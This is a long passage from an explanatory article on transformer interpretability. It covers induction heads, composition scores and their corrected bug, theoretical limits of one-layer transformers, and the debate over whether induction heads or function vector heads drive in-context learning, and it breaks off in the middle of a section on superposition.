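The later head's OV circuit reads the first four coordinates and raises the logit of the attended token by 5. It therefore adds 4.58 to "urs", 0.17 to "D" and 0.08 each to "ley" and "said". If the next token is "urs", the same head then attends to "ley", which followed "urs" earlier, and continues the name.

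This is K-composition, because the first head's output enters only the later head's keys. If we remove the first head, every score is 0 and every position gets a weight of 1/6. The later head then adds 1.67 to "D" and only 0.83 to "urs".

This mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, because nothing in it is specific to Dursleys. A copying head in a one-layer model has to rely on stored statistics about which tokens can plausibly follow which. The one-layer heads that complete "R" to "Ralph" come close to induction, but only for words that the tokeniser splits.

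When there is no earlier occurrence, the invented head spreads its attention evenly, while the trained heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and write almost nothing.

Elhage and colleagues noted a second way to form an induction head when a model keeps position patterns in the residual stream. A first-layer head can find the earlier "D" and copy its position, and the later head can use Q-composition to attend to the position after it. Their own models keep these patterns out of the stream, so they cannot use this method.

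### Scoring composition from the weights

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues measured how much a later head reads of what an earlier one writes. For K-composition the score is

‖W_QK^b W_OV^a‖_F / (‖W_QK^b‖_F ‖W_OV^a‖_F)

where ‖ ‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK^b, and the score for V-composition uses W_OV^b in its place.

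In the invented model, W_QK^b contains four entries of 4, so its norm is 8. W_OV^a contains four entries of 1, so its norm is 2. Their product also contains four entries of 4, so its norm is 8 and the K-composition score is 8 / (8 × 2) = 0.5. The Q- and V-composition scores are zero because the later head's queries and values read only the first four coordinates, while the earlier head writes only to the last four.

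The score is 0.5 rather than 1 even though the two heads fit together perfectly. When both heads use r directions with equal strength, the highest possible score is 1/√r, which is 0.125 for r = 64. Unrelated random matrices also score above zero, typically about 1/√d in a stream with d dimensions, or 0.036 for d = 768. The researchers therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

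"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" originally reported that the only significant composition in its two-layer model was K-composition involving a single first-layer head. That head attended mostly to the previous token, with some attention to the current token and the token two positions back. The second-layer heads that used its output were the induction heads. Most other heads did not seem to compose, and the paper treated them as a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

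### The correction

This picture was too simple. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in their library for speeding up calculations with low-rank matrices. The eigenvalue test for copying relies on the fact that AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The library applied the same reordering to the Frobenius norm, where it is not valid. For example, let A have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let B have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Then AB is the zero matrix, with norm 0, while BA equals A, with norm 1.

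The numerator of the K-composition score should have been the norm of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, where W_Q and W_K belong to the later head and W_O and W_V to the earlier one. The library instead computed the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ or of W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O. Both contain the product W_V W_Qᵀ, which is large only when the later head's queries read the same directions as the earlier head's values.

An induction head meets this condition because it compares the current token with a token that the earlier head moved, but other kinds of composition may not. Suppose we change the invented later head so that its queries read the last four coordinates instead of the first four. Its keys still depend entirely on the first head, and the correct K-composition score is still 0.5, but the faulty score falls to zero.

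The bug affected only one diagram, but the claim that so little composition took place was based on that diagram. The corrected version still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows more composition elsewhere, mainly between two of the induction heads and an earlier head that attends to the last several tokens. The model originally seemed to contain one clean circuit partly because the original measure happened to pick out induction and filter out the rest.

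The additional head fits what the researchers had already seen in other two-layer models, where some heads attend a little further back than the previous token. They presumed this lets an induction head match more than one token. If a text contains both "Mr D urs ley" and "Professor D umb", "D" alone doesn't determine whether "urs" or "umb" comes next, but "Mr D" does.

### Testing the explanation

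The heads' behaviour on one famous paragraph is weak evidence of how they behave in general, so Elhage and colleagues also tested them on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict such text, and text like it is uncommon in training data. The induction heads still attended to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, so stored word pairs can't explain this behaviour.

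This test shows what the heads do but not how, since a head built on copied positions would pass too. If the proposed mechanism is right, the K-composition term, W_Eᵀ W_QK^b W_OV^a W_E, should give high scores when the two tokens are the same, and the OV circuit should raise the logit of whichever token the head attends to. Both matrices should therefore pass the eigenvalue test for copying. In the invented model they are 4 and 5 times the identity matrix, so all their eigenvalues are positive. In the trained model, every induction head was near the positive extreme on both measures.

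The researchers considered whether this was circular, because they had first noticed these heads by their high K-composition. But a high score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues. If the first invented head wrote −1 instead of 1, the K-composition score would still be 0.5, but the later head would give "urs" a score of −4 and avoid attending to it. The composition score also doesn't measure the later head's OV circuit. The eigenvalue test has the weaknesses described earlier, but the prediction could easily have failed.

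Induction heads are also relevant to the dispute about attention maps. The later head's map shows that the model attended to "urs" and predicted it. But it doesn't show why the head attended to "urs", which depends on the "D" before it and on another head's output. Gradients may also fail to reveal this dependence. The sensitivity of an attention weight w to its own score is w(1 − w). If the matching score in the example were 10 instead of 4, w would be 0.9998 and its sensitivity about 0.0002. A gradient-based method would then attribute almost nothing to the earlier "D", although the head could not have found "urs" without it.

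### Removing paths by length

The composition scores suggested that no single pair of heads had much V-composition. The 144 pairs could still matter together, so Elhage and colleagues wanted to remove all of them at once. Ordinary ablation can't do this because setting a head's output to zero removes its own direct effect as well as every pair it belongs to. A pair's contribution appears separately only in the expanded equation.

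Their solution was to freeze the attention patterns and run the model several times. In the first of these runs, the researchers save each head's output but add zero to the stream in its place. In each later run, they save each head's new output but add the one saved in the previous run.

For example, suppose the stream is the single number 1, a first-layer head multiplies its input by 2, and a second-layer head multiplies its input by 3. Each head adds its output to the stream, so the stream is 1 + 2 = 3 after the first layer and 3 + 9 = 12 after the second. Expanded into paths, the same 12 is the sum of 1 from the direct path, 2 from the first head alone, 3 from the second head alone, and 6 from the second head reading the first head's output.

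| Run with fixed patterns | Added for the two heads | Computed and saved | Final stream | Paths included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 3 | 1 | direct only |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 9 | 6 | direct and single heads |
| 3 | 2 and 9 | 2 and 9 | 12 | all |

In a language model, each run gives a loss, and the difference between one run's loss and the next is the marginal effect of paths of the length that the later run adds. Each extra layer requires only one more run, but it multiplies the number of paths by 13 if each layer has 12 heads.

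In the two-layer model, adding the 144 pairs of heads reduced the loss only slightly. Most of the improvement over the direct path came from single heads, with second-layer heads contributing more than first-layer heads. This agrees with experiments by Dong and colleagues, in which short paths accounted for most of the performance of small attention networks.

Composition can still be important despite this result. The recorded attention patterns already contain all the effects of Q- and K-composition, so the second-layer heads keep attending to the right places throughout the procedure. The order of the runs also affects the result. If a pair of heads predicts something that single heads also predict, the procedure attributes it to the single heads because their contribution is added first.

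*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar experiment on a model trained on an artificial in-context learning task. The researchers fixed the second layer's attention patterns and values at their normal levels, then removed what the first-layer heads send directly to the output. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so the first layer of the trained model contributed to accuracy almost entirely through the second layer. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had also contributed directly, perhaps through skip-trigrams.

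### Virtual attention heads

Elhage and colleagues called a pair of heads linked by V-composition a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is A^b A^a and its OV matrix is W_OV^b W_OV^a. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Virtual heads may explain why the researchers often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back. Similarly, a head that finds the previous clause and one that finds the subject of a clause could combine to find the subject of the previous clause.

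"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" speculates that virtual heads are more important in larger models, partly because there are so many of them. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total, but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. An ordinary head may also be larger than a simple task needs. Recording whether a text is in the past tense takes very little information, so using a whole head with 64 dimensions for it would be wasteful. These are reasons to expect virtual heads, but the two-layer experiment offers no evidence for them.

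### Why one layer is not enough

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, but a one-layer solution that training had not found might still have existed. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that any such solution must be very large. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits per number performs induction on every text of n tokens, then h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to n.

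The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number i and wants to know the i-th bit. Only Alice may send a message. She doesn't know i, so her message must contain at least k bits.

Alice and Bob now build a text together. Before each of Alice's bits, Bob places a "?" if he wants that bit and a 0 if he doesn't, and the text ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". Induction at the final "?" gives the token after the earlier "?", which is 0, the bit Bob wants.

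With only one layer, the output at the final "?" depends on sums over positions, and each position belongs to either Alice or Bob. For each head, Alice can send Bob the weighted average of the values at her positions, along with their total weight. Bob adds his own positions and finishes the calculation. Alice's message is about a constant times h × m × p bits long, so h × m × p can't be much smaller than k. This argument fails for two layers because the second layer's keys can combine one of Bob's tokens with the bit that follows it. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of n.

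The theorem describes how a model's size must grow with the length of the text. It does not explain why the one-layer models of 2021 lacked induction heads, because they had more than the capacity it requires. The proof requires a message of about 1,000 bits for a text of 2,048 tokens, and the models' 12 heads, with 64 dimensions each, could carry 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number.

Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, locate the difficulty more exactly, using a task in which the model receives a list of keys and values and must return the value for one key. If each key shares a position with its value, one layer with one head and four dimensions is enough, at least when the head attends only to the best match. If each value comes one position after its key, as in ordinary text, a single layer needs h × m × p to be at least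 (N log N)/3 for a vocabulary of N tokens. Two layers with one head each and seven dimensions can solve this version, because the first layer copies each key to the position of its value, as the previous-token head does.

Their training experiments suggest that the practical limit is much tighter than the proven one. One-layer models with 16 or 32 dimensions learned to look up 100 pairs with over 99% accuracy when each key and its value shared a position, but accuracy was below 1% when they were in consecutive positions. Even with only ten pairs and a vocabulary of 20, the best models averaged about 22% with consecutive positions. The bound for that vocabulary is about 29, and a single head with 32 dimensions exceeds it even at one bit per number, so the theorem doesn't rule out a solution, though training did not find one.

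These bounds are measured in bits, so they don't limit a model with unlimited precision. A single layer of such a model could pack the whole text into one number and have an enormous MLP compute the answer from it, so any limit must also restrict the MLP's size. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proved the first such limit for one softmax layer. It applies to function composition, where the model must look up a value and then use it for a second lookup.

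In *Indexing*, Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) studied a simpler task, in which the model reads n bits and a number i and must output the i-th bit. If i comes last, one small softmax layer is enough, because the final token can use i in its query and the bits already carry their positions. If i comes first, small models need two layers, even with infinite precision. The first layer can copy i to the final token, and the second can then use it in a query through Q-composition. They also proved that recurrent networks and masked linear attention can't solve the task when i comes last in any fixed number of small layers, because their memory can't hold all the bits until i arrives.

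In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved that one attention layer without an MLP needs exactly m heads to tell whether the number of ones among m bits is odd, even with no limit on dimension or precision. The task with Ann, Bob, tea and coffee in the previous section is the case m = 2. One head's effect on the lead of "yes" over "no" is a fraction whose denominator, the sum of the exponentials, is always positive. Its sign therefore depends only on the numerator, which is the sum of a person term, a drink term and a constant. The earlier contradiction applies to any such sum, so one head cannot solve the task even though its attention weights can vary. With two heads, putting the fractions over a common denominator produces products of a person term and a drink term, which make a solution possible.

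The same argument covers chains of induction, where the model looks up what followed the current token, then what followed that token, and so on. A layer with k heads can't follow a chain of k + 1 steps, however wide its heads are. Ordinary induction is a single step, so for it the theorem only rules out a layer with no heads. Sanford and colleagues' result is therefore still the relevant one for the heads found in 2021.

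### How much two layers can do

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLP layers are enough for ordinary induction. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends this to heads that match the last k tokens, for any k, although its construction uses MLP layers. Earlier constructions for matching k tokens needed either k heads or a third layer.

Such constructions store several tokens in one vector by giving them different weights. For k = 2, the current token gets a weight of 1/4 and the one before it 3/4, so "Mr D" and "D Mr" produce different vectors. In the version with two heads in the first layer, one head summarises the last k tokens, including the current one, and the other summarises the k tokens before the current one. At the end of the text, a head in the second layer then attends to positions where the summary of the preceding k tokens matches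 the summary of the text's last k tokens. This resembles the corrected diagram, where two induction heads use a head that attends to the last several tokens. It is unknown whether the trained heads weight those tokens in a similar way.

Longer chains of lookups need more layers. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) shows how to follow a chain of L lookups with L + 1 layers of one head each. The matching lower bound, as summarised by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, is that small masked transformers of limited precision need about one layer per lookup. Without a mask, the number of layers needed grows only as the logarithm of the chain's length.

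Training seems to find induction heads easily, though the existence of a solution doesn't guarantee this. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training changes the weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace, and found in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length. The proof relies on the simplified architecture, so we shouldn't expect the exact numbers to carry over to ordinary language models.

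### Mapping composition in larger models

Composition scores depend only on a model's weights, so they can be computed for complete models. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured Q-, K- and V-composition between all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama has 1,024 heads and about 508,000 pairs in different layers. To make this feasible, they used the fact that the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix M is the trace of MᵀM. Cyclically reordering the factors doesn't change the trace, so this is a valid version of the shortcut that went wrong in 2021. On GPT-2 small, the method matched a direct calculation almost exactly and took a thirtieth of the time.

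Their score, unlike the 2021 one, doesn't divide by the norms of the individual matrices. Doubling a head's output weights doubles the strength of all its outgoing connections on their map but leaves the 2021 score unchanged. A strong connection may therefore reflect large weights rather than a close match between what one head writes and what another reads.

In Llama, groups of four heads share keys and values. As expected, heads in the same group had almost identical incoming K- and V-composition, with average cosine similarities of 0.997 and 0.995. This sharing restricts how such a model can build induction heads, because if one head in a group gets its keys from a previous-token head, the other three do too.

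Li and colleagues also recorded how strongly each head wrote to the stream on ordinary text, and checked whether strongly connected heads tended to be active together. Across whole models, the correlation between connection strength and shared activity was −0.03 for GPT-2 small, 0.00 for Pythia and 0.08 for Llama. It was sometimes higher within parts of the models, reaching 0.40 in Pythia's early layers and 0.20 in GPT-2's middle and late layers.

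These low correlations are only weak evidence against the composition scores. A previous-token head can write at every position, while the induction head that depends on it writes mainly when text repeats, so their activity doesn't have to be correlated. But the low correlations do support the researchers' caution that composition measured from weights shows whether heads can communicate, not whether the model uses that capacity. Their map also leaves out the MLP layers, which can change or pass on what one head writes before another head reads it.

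## Induction heads in larger models: how much learning from the prompt they explain

Elhage and colleagues reported that induction heads explain in-context learning in their small attention-only models. Testing this in larger models is harder because nobody can yet read the weights of a model with many MLP layers in the same way. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues therefore relied on indirect evidence in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size, and called their evidence preliminary.

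Olsson and colleagues compared 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, with and without MLPs. The full-scale ones had 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a head as an induction head if it passed the test on repeated random tokens described in the previous section and also raised the logit of the token it attended to. This definition includes heads built on copied positions, and they saw signs that GPT-2 has some.

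### A sudden change early in training

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. It rose to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. At that level, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

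Induction heads formed in the same window of training. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the training loss, even though that loss averages over all kinds of text. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The models' predictions of individual tokens changed as expected from induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

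However, this evidence is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn to compose layers in general at this point, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. The timing is also less precise in the full-scale models, which had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones. A constant score after the change also doesn't mean that the same mechanism keeps producing it.

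### Changing the architecture and removing heads

To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues made induction easier to learn. Their "smeared key" models mix each position's key with the one before it:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Each head learns its own α, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose σ(α) is 0.1 and a query for "D" scores 8 against the key of "D" and 0 against other keys. In the text "D urs ley said D", "urs" then scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the first "D" scores 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the head can find "urs" without help from an earlier layer.

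With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the shared timing because it comes from an intervention. But it shows only that induction is enough to produce the improvement in small models, and a 40-layer model may have other ways to achieve it.

The strongest evidence came from ablation, which suggested that induction heads produced almost all of the measured in-context learning in small attention-only models. Removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning, probably because the damaged model could no longer predict some tokens by other means and gained more from copying. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but this is harder to interpret because attention and MLP layers can produce in-context learning together.

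Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the full-scale models. The compute needed to remove every head in turn grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much. They rated their best evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
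| They contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also looked for induction heads in the large models that do more than literal copying, and described three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. One copied text literally. Another followed a sentence through its English, French and German versions, attending to the word whose translation should come next. A third handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it attended evenly to four equally common types.

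These heads make it plausible that one mechanism handles both copying and more abstract patterns. But three chosen examples can't show how much of in-context learning such heads account for. The translation head's copying score was also only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the head that copies literally.

Later studies supplied some of the missing ablations. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measured how often a model recalling a list goes from one item to the item that followed it in the list. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probability was 0.98. Removing 50 of the model's induction heads lowered it to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters left them unable to predict artificial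 sequences better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but still beat chance. So induction heads are causally important in fairly large models too, at least for tasks that depend on repeating or continuing a sequence.

### How much the simple account leaves out

The usual explanation of how an induction head works may be incomplete, even in a small model. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to measure how complete such an explanation is. An explanation of a network implies that some of the network's internal activity doesn't matter. Researchers replace that activity with activity from another text and check whether the model still performs as well.

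*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied causal scrubbing to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, using texts that ended in tokens for which induction is often useful. The loss was normally 0.160 and rose to 0.213 when the outputs of both heads came from unrelated texts. An explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 gap that it recovers.

In the simple account, the queries depend only on the current token, the keys only on the previous token as copied by one first-layer head, and the values only on the token at the attended position. This account recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.194. The researchers then allowed the heads to use more information.

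| Account | Queries (%) | Keys (%) | Values (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Add all first-layer heads, with attention patterns taken from unrelated text | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unchanged for queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Instead, assume three of those heads attend only to the current token when forming queries | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

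The simple account did worst on queries. Several first-layer heads attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it, which changes its vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads rely on the changed vector. The induction heads also use more than one token of context, as the corrected composition scores in the 2021 framework had suggested. The 91% account recovers the most but explains less than the 86% account, because it keeps the normal behavior of four heads, while the 86% account is more specific about what three of them do.

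A score of 35% doesn't mean that the simple account is 35% correct, because scores can be negative or exceed 100%, and errors in one part make the others less useful. For instance, if the head attends to the wrong position, even perfect values don't help. In every row, the last figure is close to the product of the other three, which for the simple account is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36.

These results are consistent with the claim that the heads perform induction, but they show that a previous-token head and an induction head are not a self-contained pair, even in a model with only 16 heads. A larger model has far more components that could contribute to the queries and keys, so the two-head account would probably leave out more.

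### Function vector heads

Research on few-shot learning raised a different challenge. In few-shot learning, a prompt shows several examples of a task and the model must do the next one. After "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, big →", for example, the model should answer "small". Literal induction does not help much here, because "big" has not appeared earlier in the prompt.

Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, found that models form an internal vector, called a function vector, that represents the task. Adding the vector for antonyms to a model's activity can make the model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them. The heads that produce these vectors are called function vector heads.

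In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. A head scores highly if this replacement makes the model more likely to give the right answer. They identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens.

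Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function vector score, and in seven of the 12 models none did. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the top heads on one score were at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Ablating induction heads could therefore also remove some function vector heads.

To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the highest-scoring heads of each kind but kept any that were in the top 2% for the other kind. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap grew with model size.

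This is strong evidence against induction heads as the main source of few-shot accuracy in the larger models. However, the comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because they are identified by their effect on few-shot answers, while induction heads are identified only by their attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found the heads and measured accuracy on separate tasks, which prevents direct overlap but doesn't remove this advantage.

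"Induction head" describes where a head attends and what it copies, while "function vector head" describes the effect of a head's output, so a function vector head might still use a form of pattern matching to work out the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that function vector heads are a mixed category. In three Pythia models, some of the heads most sensitive to the examples' answers worked against the correct prediction. An ablation that removes these heads along with those that support the correct prediction measures only their net effect.

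Training histories suggest a connection between induction heads and function vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had earlier scored highly as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggested that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn a better one. Alternatively, these heads may keep doing induction alongside other work, which would lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt preferred the first explanation because removing function vector heads with little induction behaviour still did serious damage. However, some function vector heads never behaved like induction heads, so they don't all need to start with induction.

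### Two meanings of in-context learning

Part of the disagreement comes from using one name for two measurements. Olsson and colleagues measured how much loss falls over the course of a text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy after a set of examples. Olsson and colleagues knew about both measurements and chose the first because it is more general and does not depend on which tasks are chosen.

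When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with the loss measure, the order reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference between early and late loss more than removing function vector heads did, although the two effects became closer in size as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three models of different designs. It also found that function vector heads matter more than induction heads for predicting early tokens (after the first few), but that induction heads become the more important of the two later in the text.

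The loss measure can miss function vector heads. Suppose, for example, a model's loss is 2.6 nats at token 50 and 2.2 at token 500.

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| Without function vector heads | 2.80 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 2.65 | 2.45 | 0.20 |

Removing function vector heads worsens the predictions at both positions equally, so the difference between them stays the same. By this measure the heads contribute nothing, even though the model depends on them for both predictions.

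The same weakness explains a puzzle in the 2022 results. After the sudden change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had about the same score. Larger models are much better at learning from a prompt, so the score probably misses part of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, but the measurement starts at token 50. Their evidence that induction heads drive the fall in loss after token 50 is therefore compatible with other heads being responsible for most of the performance on few-shot tasks.

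The two papers' results for small models conflict. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models below 160 million parameters, removing induction heads or function-vector heads affected the loss measure no more than removing random heads, but Olsson and colleagues had their clearest causal results for induction heads in small models. The two groups used different models and ablation methods, and Yin and Steinhardt left in place induction heads that also scored highly for function vectors. Neither paper shows which of these differences explains the conflict.

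### How the training data selects a mechanism

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy built a setting in which both kinds of mechanism appear. They trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Their chains had ten states, but two are enough to show what a model could learn.

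Suppose the model was trained on only two chains. In the first, the state changes 80% of the time, and in the second it stays the same 80% of the time. The model has now seen "A B A B A A B A" and must predict the next state.

| Strategy | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| Use how often each state has occurred | 0.375 |
| Use what followed A earlier | 0.75 |
| Recognise the chain from how often each state has occurred | 0.50 |
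| Recognise the chain from pairs of neighbouring states | 0.80 |

The third strategy fails here because both chains visit A and B equally often. The fourth works well because the sequence contains six changes and one repeat, which makes the first chain 1,024 times as likely as the second. Recognising a known chain takes less text than estimating its probabilities from scratch, but it works only for chains in the training set.

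The trained models used all four strategies under different conditions. For the second, they formed an induction head that averages over everything that followed the current state. For the fourth, they formed a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues called a task recognition head:

φ = average of λ(s_{i−1}, s_i) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(s_n, φ)

The first attention layer brings neighbouring states together, and the first MLP layer turns each pair into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors into a task vector φ, and the second MLP layer, ψ, combines φ with the current state s_n to predict the next one. λ must be a nonlinear function of the pair, because averaging a linear function would preserve only how often each state occurred. When the researchers moved φ from one chain's sequence into another's, the model used the first chain's probabilities, which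 is good causal evidence that φ identifies the chain.

The number of training chains determined which circuit the models ended up with. With fewer than about 94, the models went straight to recognising chains. With more, they suddenly formed an induction head and could handle chains they had never seen. If there were fewer than an estimated 7,000 chains, they later switched to recognition and lost this ability. With more than that, they should keep the induction head indefinitely.

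Gibson and colleagues attributed the two thresholds to different causes. The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. It roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the induction circuit, and it rose tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the model the identity of the chain. The upper threshold seems to be a capacity limit. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP lowered it tenfold.

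Their analysis also gives a reason why the change that Olsson and colleagues observed was abrupt. Neither of the two heads behind induction helps much without the other. If the benefit is roughly the product of their strengths, raising both from 0 to 0.1 gains 0.01, while raising both to 1 gains 1. The loss therefore barely falls at first. Small statistical biases, such as a chain being slightly more likely than average to return to the state it has just left, push both strengths upwards. Once both are large enough, the loss drops sharply.

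In the simplest version of this theory, the waiting time grows as N/log N for sequences of length N, so going from 1,024 to 2,048 states makes the wait about 1.8 times as long. The quadratic growth that Muşat and colleagues found would make it four times as long. Gibson and colleagues found that their formula doesn't capture the effects of more sophisticated training algorithms and position encodings, so neither rate is a safe prediction for a language model.

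The switch from induction to task vectors resembles the change that Yin and Steinhardt saw in individual heads. But in the Markov models the switch is a form of overfitting, whereas few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models kept improving as function vector heads developed. The task recognition circuit can generalise too. A simplified model without an induction head predicted new chains almost as well as possible when it had enough training chains and a task vector large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. Good performance on unfamiliar tasks therefore can't show which mechanism a model uses.

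It is also unclear what K, the number of tasks, would be for ordinary text, where tasks overlap and have no natural boundaries. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), which introduced the Markov-chain task, argued that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms and that claims about it may not hold across all settings. If so, the share of in-context learning that induction heads explain has to be measured separately for each model and kind of task.

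## A one-layer model with an MLP layer: reading the weights in 2026

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues could turn every weight of their one-layer model into a table because the model had no MLP layer. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

One obstacle is that path expansion works only for linear steps, and the MLP's ReLU isn't linear. At "sat", the neuron in the invented model receives 2 from the embedding and −1.446 from the attention head, so it outputs ReLU(2 − 1.446) = 0.554. Applying ReLU to each input separately and adding the results gives 2 + 0 = 2. Researchers therefore can't divide the neuron's output into one share per path.

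In a one-layer model, they can get around this by ending some paths at the neurons and starting new ones there. This gives two tables, W_I W_E from tokens to neurons and W_U W_O from neurons to logits, but the tables help only if the neurons can be interpreted. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, studied a one-layer model with an MLP layer and described it as, in some sense, "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Cammarata recounts that the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

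### Five features in two dimensions

Many researchers blamed superposition for these unreadable neurons. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, used a small network that shows how it works:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

The matrix W squeezes a list of features, x, into fewer dimensions. Its transpose expands the result again, and the network tries to reproduce the original list. With five features and two dimensions, training can arrange the features as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. Each feature then has a weight of 1 to itself, cos 72° = 0.31 to its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 to the other two. If we choose b = −0.31, the network gives these results:

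| Features present | Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | before b and ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 | output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | before b and ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

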